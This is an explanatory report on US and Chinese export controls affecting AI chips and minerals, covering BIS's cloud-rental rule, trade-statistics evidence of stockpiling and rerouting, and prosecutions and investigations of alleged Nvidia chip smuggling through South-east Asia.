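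Suppose a cloud company has three sites in Europe with 2,000 H100s each, and one customer rents 700 chips at each site. The customer uses 11.1 million TPP per site and 33.2 million in all.

| Customer | Are the sites linked? | Largest total that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with headquarters in China | No | 11.1 million | No |
| Company with headquarters in China | Yes | 33.2 million | Yes |
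| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | 33.2 million | Yes |
| Japanese company, for its own use | Yes | 0 | No |
| Japanese company training a model for a Chinese company | Yes | 33.2 million | Yes |

The Japanese company's two rows differ because BIS also counts computing power that a permitted customer uses to train or supply models for a Chinese company. The contract, chips and payments could be the same in both cases, so the cloud company would have to ask the customer whom the model was for.

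The customer's share of each site, 35% of the chips in the example, also matters. If each site had only 700 chips and the Chinese company rented them all, a licence would be necessary even without any links. BIS now holds that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" already applies when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. It encourages companies that have broken the rule to report themselves, according to WilmerHale.

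Operators have growing reasons to link their sites. Large clusters need more electricity and cooling than one location can easily supply (Tom's Hardware, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). The cloud company WhiteFibre sells access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster (Lagonsin, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, 2026). Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make each part less useful for a single large training run, and limiting such runs is much of the rule's purpose.

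The definition is harder to apply when the sites belong to different owners. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators and split a training run among them, since researchers have found ways to train over ordinary internet connections. Whether that makes the sites "linked" is debatable. Each operator would probably know only about its own 700 chips, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge.

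### Recommender systems

BIS exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos or products to show. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and how the supplier checked. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Katten found the exemption inconsistent with a passage in the rule's introduction, which implies that operators who serve recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

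BIS's reason for exempting recommender systems is that they "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, could benefit a great deal from the exemption. An operator would have to be confident that the rented chips were used only for recommendations, although the same chips can train a language model. Even if ByteDance fully complied with the exemption, it could move its recommendation work to rented chips abroad and use its chips in China for other models. The more work a company can move this way, the more the exemption weakens the rule.

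### Five countries with a diversion risk

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of quantity or customer. BIS aimed this requirement at physical smuggling, because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the export rules. When officials review an application, they consider the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS.

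Recipients with an American headquarters or parent don't need this licence, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it rents no more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies. This limit on renting doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported, so a Chinese company could rent any number of H100s in Texas.

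### Arguments about the rule

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority to restrict renting. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the agency power over exports, but BIS had said for years that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

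BIS can reply that the rule formally applies to chips. It already asks exporters what a buyer will do with a good, and it calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is stronger for new shipments than for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago, where BIS has to describe a change of customer as a transfer of the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these data centres would break without a licence. BIS may get its way without winning that argument in court, since an operator who ignored the 90-day deadline would risk losing access to the next generation of American chips.

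The threshold of 757 H100s is generous for the customers it covers, which the United States already forbids to buy any of these chips without a licence. WilmerHale calls it "notably low", at less than half the small buyer's allowance in the Diffusion Rule. But that allowance was for buyers in permitted countries, and it renewed every year, so a buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years.

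Operators have a better case when they complain about the burden. A data centre in Europe with no Chinese customers must still check who owns its customers, because its chip supplier will ask. Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into contracts, and advises banks that finance data centres to add export controls to their checks. Resellers are a particular problem because they may not want to reveal their customers to a competitor. Large cloud companies can spread these costs over many customers, so the rule probably favours them over small ones.

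The argument for the rule is that the earlier controls did more to restrict where chips were located than who could use them. BIS says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. It argues that large amounts of rented computing power could help a foreign military develop weapons or run cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns.

Some people who accept this purpose might still prefer renting to the alternatives, because a government can have a rented service cut off but can't recall smuggled chips. If the rule leads Chinese companies to smuggle more chips or buy more domestic ones, the United States will have given up that control. Data centres have until February 2027 to apply for licences, so there is no evidence yet of how they or their customers will respond.

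### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models on computers abroad, but not from offering foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. BIS made a similar distinction in 2009 between handing over a technology and letting customers use it remotely.

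The distinction makes more sense for models than for chips. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model over the internet gets its answers but not the model itself, whereas a company that rents chips can train its own model and keep it after the rental ends. Remote access also brings Chinese developers revenue and users abroad, which gives Beijing a commercial reason to allow it.

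## Trade statistics on stockpiling and rerouting

Economists look for stockpiling and rerouting in customs statistics, which record most shipments of machines, memory chips and metals. These statistics omit rented computing power because no goods cross a border.

### Reading two sets of records

When a German company ships a machine to Armenia, German customs should record an export and Armenian customs an import. Economists use the term "mirror statistics" for a partner's records of a country's trade. They depend on these records for Russia because it stopped publishing detailed trade figures after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Korhonen and Simola (2024) of the Bank of Finland therefore studied Russia's imports using the exports that its largest trading partners reported.

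The exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly. According to *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), the importer's figure is usually higher because it includes insurance and freight and because customs officers check imports more carefully to collect duties. Shipping times also cause mismatches, since goods that leave in December may arrive in January. If Armenia normally records $105 of imports for every $100 that Germany records as exports, the gap means little. If Armenia's figure falls to $30 in the month a restriction begins and stays there, freight costs and shipping times cannot explain the drop.

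Economists also look for sudden jumps in the imports of the target's neighbours. A jump can have innocent causes, such as a growing local economy or buyers switching suppliers. *Investigation into sanctions violations*, a guide from the Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, recommends checking whether Western goods have merely replaced goods from elsewhere. It adds that some of the extra exports to Turkey and the United Arab Emirates go to conflict zones in the Middle East.

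A rise in a third country's exports to the target is also ambiguous. CEPII (2025), a French research centre on the world economy, distinguishes switching to another supplier from circumvention, in which the restricted product itself reaches the target. A Russian factory can buy a Chinese pump instead of a German one without anyone breaking a European rule, but someone may have broken one if the factory gets the German pump through a dealer in Turkey. Both count as leakage if the Chinese pump does the same job, but a government can prosecute only the second.

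To separate the effect of restrictions from general trends, economists compare exports of restricted goods with exports of other goods. If exports of restricted goods to Armenia double while exports of other goods there rise by 60%, and neither changes elsewhere, restricted goods have grown 25% relative to the others (2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25). This is a cautious measure of rerouting because it subtracts the growth in unrestricted goods. Many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, so some of those goods may also have been rerouted through Armenia.

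Prices are harder to interpret because trade statistics rarely give the price of a particular model. Economists instead divide a shipment's value by its weight or the number of items. If Russia buys ten $100 bearings one year and ten $200 bearings the next, the average price doubles, whether it is paying more for the same bearing or buying better ones.

### Chipmaking machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the short notice of its 2022 rule by citing concerns about chipmaking machines as well as supercomputer parts. It predicted that Chinese buyers would have used a six-month delay to acquire machines they needed to make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such machines, introduced their own restrictions later, and Chinese imports in the meantime give some idea of how much buyers can acquire during a delay.

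In the third quarter of 2023 China imported $8.75 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, 93% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Imports of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, rose nearly fourfold. In December, the last month before new Dutch restrictions, lithography imports from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion, up almost 1,000% from a low base of about $100 million a year earlier, The Edge Singapore reported. Buyers still did not get everything they wanted, because the Dutch manufacturer ASML had cancelled some shipments of its best machines at the request of the US government.

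These figures overstate the stockpiling. Manufacturers take six months to a year to deliver such machines, so buyers placed their orders for the third-quarter arrivals between mid-2022 and early 2023, some of them before the American rule existed. Imports were also weak in 2022, which makes the increase in 2023 look larger. Chinese customs data show imports of equipment for making integrated circuits rising 46% to $27.4 billion in 2023, according to Hsiao in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. On a broader definition, the total was nearly $40 billion, which Quartz noted was below the $41 billion of 2021.

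Chinese companies bought $38 billion worth of chipmaking tools from the world's five largest suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a congressional investigation described in TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025). China provided about 39% of those suppliers' revenue. Early buying alone doesn't explain the increase, because purchases should have fallen afterwards. Chinese factories were expanding, and many of the machines they wanted were still legal to buy, so much of this spending was probably ordinary investment.

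The gap between American and allied rules persisted. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American restrictions six months late or never. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese manufacturers charge extra for fast delivery. BIS had refused a six-month delay in its own rule, but its allies' timetables allowed one for some of the same kinds of machines.

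Lithography machines are not used up as Japan's 1941 oil reserves were, so the purchases delay the effect of the Dutch rule for as long as the machines are good enough for the chips China wants to make.

### High-bandwidth memory

Each AI chip uses a fixed number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, which makes it easier to estimate how long a stockpile will last.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024. The rule took effect that day, but the compliance dates came later. According to Patel and colleagues, full compliance was due on 31 December, and Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of the memory in the month between. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that those stacks were likely worth over $1 billion. Journalists had reported for months that the restrictions were coming, so buyers had time to prepare even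 before the announcement.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at about eight stacks per chip. The 7 million stacks bought in a rush in the final month were enough for roughly 870,000 chips. That is about a year of production, since they put Huawei's entire 2025 output of Ascend chips at 805,000. Huawei reached a similar figure in an internal assessment, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS. TrendForce reports that CSIS thought much of the stock might have come from Samsung before the rule took effect, possibly through shell companies.

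In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of that year. They forecast that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips. Huawei also had a stock of 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, which they expected to last until about mid-2026. If these forecasts are right, the stockpile delayed the effect of the memory rule by a year, after which the rule would sharply reduce output. The forecasts come from a research firm's model of the supply chain. They could not have come from customs data, which do not show which company holds a stock or how fast it uses it.

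### H20 chips

Chinese companies also prepared for a ban on Nvidia's H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

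Most of the H20 chips the companies had ordered did not arrive before the April ban. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion worth of them that quarter, so an estimate of the stockpile based on orders would have been several times too large.

Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. This is equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has 15% of an H100's peak performance, so the estimate implies about 1.5 million H20s at around $12,000 each, which is consistent with the price implied by the rush orders. But the $18 billion covers all H20 purchases, including many chips that companies used as they arrived. Only the chips they bought earlier than they otherwise would have were a stockpile.

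The ban was too short to show how long that stock would have lasted. Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports. Chinese H20 purchases fell after April 2025 partly because buyers had stocked up, partly because of the American ban, and later because of the Chinese restrictions.

### Goods lost on the way through Russia

The most detailed studies of rerouting concern Russia. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move among the four countries with few checks. European exports to the other three often travel overland through Russia, where trucks can unload instead of continuing.

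Chupilkin and colleagues, economists connected with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, used monthly export data from January 2017 to December 2023 to compare about 2,200 product groups that the European Union (EU) had wholly or partly restricted with other products. After March 2022, exports from the EU and Britain to Russia fell by more than half. Their exports of restricted goods to the three neighbours rose by 20% to 45% more than their exports of other goods, although the two had followed similar trends before the war. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

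Many of the goods never reached the country named on the export papers. Before 2022, the three neighbours' recorded imports from Europe roughly matched Europe's recorded exports to them. In 2022 and again in 2023, more than $2 billion of this trade was missing from the neighbours' records. From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded 89% to 110% of the vehicle parts that Europe reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. For one category of engine parts, the share fell from 95% to 17%. Overall, 50% to 60% of the suspicious trade through the three countries seems to have disappeared in transit.

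Further comparisons support the economists' explanation. Trade between the EU and India, which has no border with the customs union, showed no such gap. The gap was much smaller for countries just outside the union, probably because a lorry leaving the union for Uzbekistan has to pass a customs post that records its exit. After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods declined relative to trade in unrestricted ones, which would not have happened if the gap were purely a statistical error.

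The extra exports to the three neighbours came to only about 10% of the fall in direct European exports of restricted goods to Russia, but the share was far higher for some products. For more than 450 product groups, the extra exports replaced over half of the lost direct trade, and for portable computers they exceeded it. The 10% average would not reassure a government that mainly wanted to stop those products.

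The trade was small for the exporters but large for the intermediary countries. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* calls it a rounding error for German and Italian exporters, but concludes that it was too large to be meeting local demand in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Chupilkin and colleagues calculate that the additional Western trade was equivalent to 8% to 11% of 2022 output in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Including additional imports from China and Turkey, the figure for Kyrgyzstan was up to 90%.

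Banks seem to have limited the rerouting. It was much weaker for products that sellers usually insure with letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment and has to check the customer first.

These estimates depend on what companies declare, so they miss goods that smugglers declare to neither country. The product groups are also broad, and the restriction covered only certain items in some of them, so part of the trade may have been legal even if it went straight to Moscow.

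### Battlefield goods

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a joint list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs most for its weapons, from microchips to computer-controlled machine tools. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of them. The July 2026 edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) reports that the total value of these imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased Russia's need for the goods. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, and direct exports from the countries imposing the restrictions almost disappeared.

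The averages hide large differences between goods. China has replaced almost all the static converters (devices that change one form of electric current into another) that Russia once bought from Europe. Machine tools are the only category on the list in which Russian imports have grown since 2022. For two kinds of microchip, Hong Kong took over most of the trade, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of those chips are still Western products shipped by a longer route. They found little evidence that the restricting countries had rerouted battlefield goods on a large scale through Russia's customs union. Like the 10% estimate, this suggests that the Caucasus and Central Asia were a secondary route.

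An earlier study, *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* by Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It reported in April 2024 that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had recovered to near their pre-invasion level. Hilgenstock worked on both studies, so a difference in outlook probably doesn't explain the change. The 2026 tracker uses other countries' reported sales to Russia, which omit goods that intermediaries conceal or governments don't report. KSE Institute (2026) names the UAE as the most important gap, because it publishes no product-level trade data and has been a centre for evading these restrictions. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that their data still cover 97% to 98% of Russia's imports, but any such estimate requires guessing how much trade is missing from the data.

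Investigators have also taken Russian weapons apart. KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production* describes a study of almost 2,800 foreign components from equipment that Russia lost on the battlefield. Such finds prove that foreign parts reach Russian weapons, but they cannot show how many weapons Russia failed to build for lack of parts. Some of the components may also have been stockpiled before the war.

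### What Russia pays

Economists' estimates of the price premium that Russia pays range from about 10% to 300%, largely because the studies compare different things.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Price Russia pays China for battlefield goods, against the price China's other customers pay | About 300% higher in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Price Russia pays all suppliers for battlefield goods, against the world price | Under 50% higher for most of the war |
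| Simola | Price rises for restricted goods from China, against other goods | 40–60% larger |
| Simola | Price of restricted goods from Central Asia | Doubled |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Price rises for dual-use and industrial goods from China, against unrestricted goods, 2022–23 | 10–15% larger |

The Bank of Finland figures come from Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, a review of recent research.

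The two figures from Risinger and Hilgenstock can both be true, even though China supplies most of these goods. For example, if the world price of a part is $10, China sells its own version to most customers for $3, and Russia pays China $12, then Russia's premium is 300% over what China's other customers pay and 20% over the world price. Russia would be paying slightly more than the price of a Western part for a Chinese one. Simola cites Russian survey data in which companies often rated the substitutes as worse.

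Not all of the premium is due to the restrictions. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other customers did, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. The figures also depend on how the researchers treat extreme values, which are common in trade data. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes.

Dividing the value of trade by its price gives a rough estimate of quantity. If Russia's spending on battlefield goods halved while prices rose by 50%, it was buying about a third as much as before. With a constant elasticity of demand, a 50% premium would cause that fall only if the elasticity were about 2.7, which is implausibly high for a country at war. Either sellers and banks refused part of the trade at any price, or the records are missing goods or payments to middlemen.

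Prices also show an effect of thresholds. The EU restricted many luxury goods only above a certain value, such as €300 for most clothing. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price of luxury exports to Russia fell by around 30% relative to the expected trend. Customs data cannot show whether exporters obeyed the rule by sending cheaper goods or declared expensive ones at a price below the threshold.

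### Antimony, gallium and germanium

China's restrictions on mineral exports to the United States leaked in a similar way. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced the memory rule, China banned exports of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States. Antimony is used in batteries, flame retardants and ammunition, and gallium and germanium in semiconductors and military equipment. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Swedish Institute of International Affairs, 2025) interprets China's 2023 and 2024 mineral controls mainly as a response to American technology restrictions.

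China produced almost half of the world's mined antimony in 2023, nearly 60% of refined germanium and 99% of refined gallium, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. The article also cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a ban on gallium and germanium alone could cost the American economy $3.4 billion.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that antimony was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. Customs records it cited showed that the two countries sent more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides there between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in the previous three years combined (Visit in Rajasthan, *Bypassing China's critical minerals export ban*). The records also showed that at least one Chinese-owned company was involved (BNN Bloomberg, *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban*, 2025).

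The case for rerouting is stronger for antimony than for most goods, because local production cannot explain the jump. The Sun Malaysia, which also carried the Reuters report, adds that neither Thailand nor Mexico mines much antimony and that each has only one smelter, with Mexico's reopening only in April 2025. Some of the metal may have come from ore that the Thai smelter bought elsewhere. But an executive at Publican, which vets shipments, called the transshipment clear and consistent, while acknowledging that trade data did not show which companies were involved.

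In mid-2025, American imports of all three minerals were on track to equal or exceed their levels before the ban, at higher prices. The ban therefore worked more like a tax than a cutoff, and the Geological Survey's estimate of the damage would apply only to a ban that stopped the minerals from arriving. Refined antimony is easier to reroute than a machine with a serial number because one batch is interchangeable with another.

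China suspended the ban on 9 November 2025 as part of its trade truce with the United States. Pillsbury gives the suspension's end date as 27 November 2026. China extended a parallel suspension of its rare-earth controls earlier that month, but it is unclear whether it did the same for these minerals. The prohibition on exports to American military users remained in force throughout, though officials would struggle to enforce it on a metal that has already passed through a third country.

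The truce also left the status of the older rules unclear. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, the White House announced that China would in effect remove all the controls it had imposed since 2023. But the Chinese notice suspended the 2024 ban and did not mention the 2023 licence requirements.

### AI chips in South-east Asia

The unusually high chip imports of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand would be a warning sign under the method used for Armenia, but they are weaker evidence of rerouting because many of the chips may have stayed in local data centres.

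C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead. It used Chinese government records, South-east Asian trade data and company registers to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight chips.

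The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Sellers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The purchases are small, but the findings identify the end users, which national import totals never do. A government worried about military research may care more about 56 chips in these laboratories than about a larger number at an advertising company.

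C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The 50 diverted shipments are worth 0.3% of that, but this does not mean that diversion is rare, because the import figure includes chips that may have stayed in Malaysian data centres, and the 50 shipments are only those that left a clear trace.

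C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the flow. It counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned, and its search of Chinese government records covered only six months. Private companies do not have to publish their purchases, as public universities often do. Smugglers can also list a server as something else or keep it out of the records.

Restricted AI chips are hard to find in trade data because BIS sets its thresholds by total processing performance and performance density, which customs forms don't record. Trade statistics group goods by codes such as "processors and controllers", which can cover both a cheap component and a restricted AI processor. Once a manufacturer installs the processor in a server, the shipment may appear under computers. The EU's restrictions on Russia largely followed customs codes, so economists could compare restricted and unrestricted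 goods across thousands of products. To do the same for AI chips, they would first have to know which model each shipment contained.

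## Smuggling cases and estimates of the total

Court documents contain much of the information missing from customs records, including the chip model, the seller and sometimes the buyer in China. American and Singaporean prosecutors have brought a series of cases since early 2025, the largest over servers worth $2.5 billion. Researchers combine these cases with journalists' interviews of Chinese dealers to estimate how many restricted chips have reached China. Courts have not yet tested most of the large allegations, and every estimate of the total depends on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

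### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips (Justice Department, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Wally Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior executive, Steven Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

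Prosecutors say that brokers found customers in China, and that Liaw and Chang then had a company in South-east Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers in its own name, with false records presenting it as the final user. Super Micro delivered many of the servers through its Taiwan facilities, they say, and Company-1 hired a logistics firm to repack them and send them on to China.

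The chain took advantage of differences in licensing rules. A Chinese buyer needed a licence that officials would almost certainly have refused, while a local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia generally needed none until November 2026. Super Micro's compliance staff were therefore the main check on the sales, and the defendants allegedly wrote the false records to mislead them.

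Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth arrived in China between late April and mid-May 2025, but gave no total. Epoch AI quotes a further allegation that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went there, and so assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that Company-1 provided 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025.

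On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt or show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

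### Why the inspections failed

Super Micro audited Company-1's servers in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected them in December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Sun and a broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas before the government's visit, and security cameras filmed them doing it.

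Comparing labels with a list shows where the labels are, but not whether they are on real products or dummies. Company-1 also controlled the warehouse and knew that inspectors were coming, and two of the defendants worked for the manufacturer whose auditors they were allegedly deceiving. Even an audit that exposed the dummies in August would have come three months too late to stop the $510 million in shipments that spring.

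A working server connected to a network is harder to fake than a boxed one. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), propose that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Owners would have to repeat the proof periodically, so a chip that left the warehouse would soon fail the check.

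### Megaspeed

No prosecutor has publicly charged Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The Justice and Commerce Departments began investigating it in 2024, according to a joint statement summarised in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singapore police later inspected a site and questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

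The main evidence of smuggling by Megaspeed is that about 50,000 of its chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI quotes a news report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found servers holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest could be in China, in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of Megaspeed's chips went to China and sold for several times their retail price. The same article cites a Straits Times report that Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks without their chips.

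Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in data centres in Malaysia. The country's trade ministry is investigating and stressed that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared", according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Customs officers are still checking, so both statements can be true.

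On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy American goods. BIS cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). BIS can therefore list a company without proving that it diverted anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

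Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's chip purchases, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan and BIS had omitted a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that BIS's other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed's applications by default.

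### Cases in Singapore and Texas

Singapore police arrested the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company and former Nvidia partner, in February 2025. Prosecutors say two other companies bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips. The case now involves five people and six companies, and the chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

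The Singapore charges mostly concern fraud against the companies that supplied the servers, so convictions would not in themselves prove that the chips went to China. Bloomberg found more direct evidence for a few of the chips. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, Bloomberg reporters traced 22 Dell servers from their sale to Aperia to a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang, and checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

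In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with more than $50 million in funding wired from China. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

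Based on Hsu's plea, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of his chips as having reached China. If those chips accounted for the full $160 million, each would have cost about $90,000, far more than Chinese dealers were charging for an H100. Much of the $160 million therefore probably represents chips that never arrived. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

| Case | Allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
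|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to Company-1, at least $510 million worth of which went to China | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared in court |
| Megaspeed | Diversion of some of its 136,000 imported chips | Under investigation in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia; no public charges; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia | 917 servers bought from suppliers by fraud and resold | Charges in Singapore; the chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
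| Hao Global | Exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million | Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty; prosecutors have charged two other men |

### Nvidia's replies

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review of Megaspeed had also found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. After the Super Micro indictment, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "a losing proposition" because it does not service smuggled systems.

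Huang changed his position at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged the smuggling but blamed "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

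Senators doubted Huang's account partly because he testified that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", although he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*. He also had an affair from late 2024 to early 2026 with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. He said he had never given her confidential information. Lawmakers who questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private the day before Huang testified said Teter had contradicted him, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

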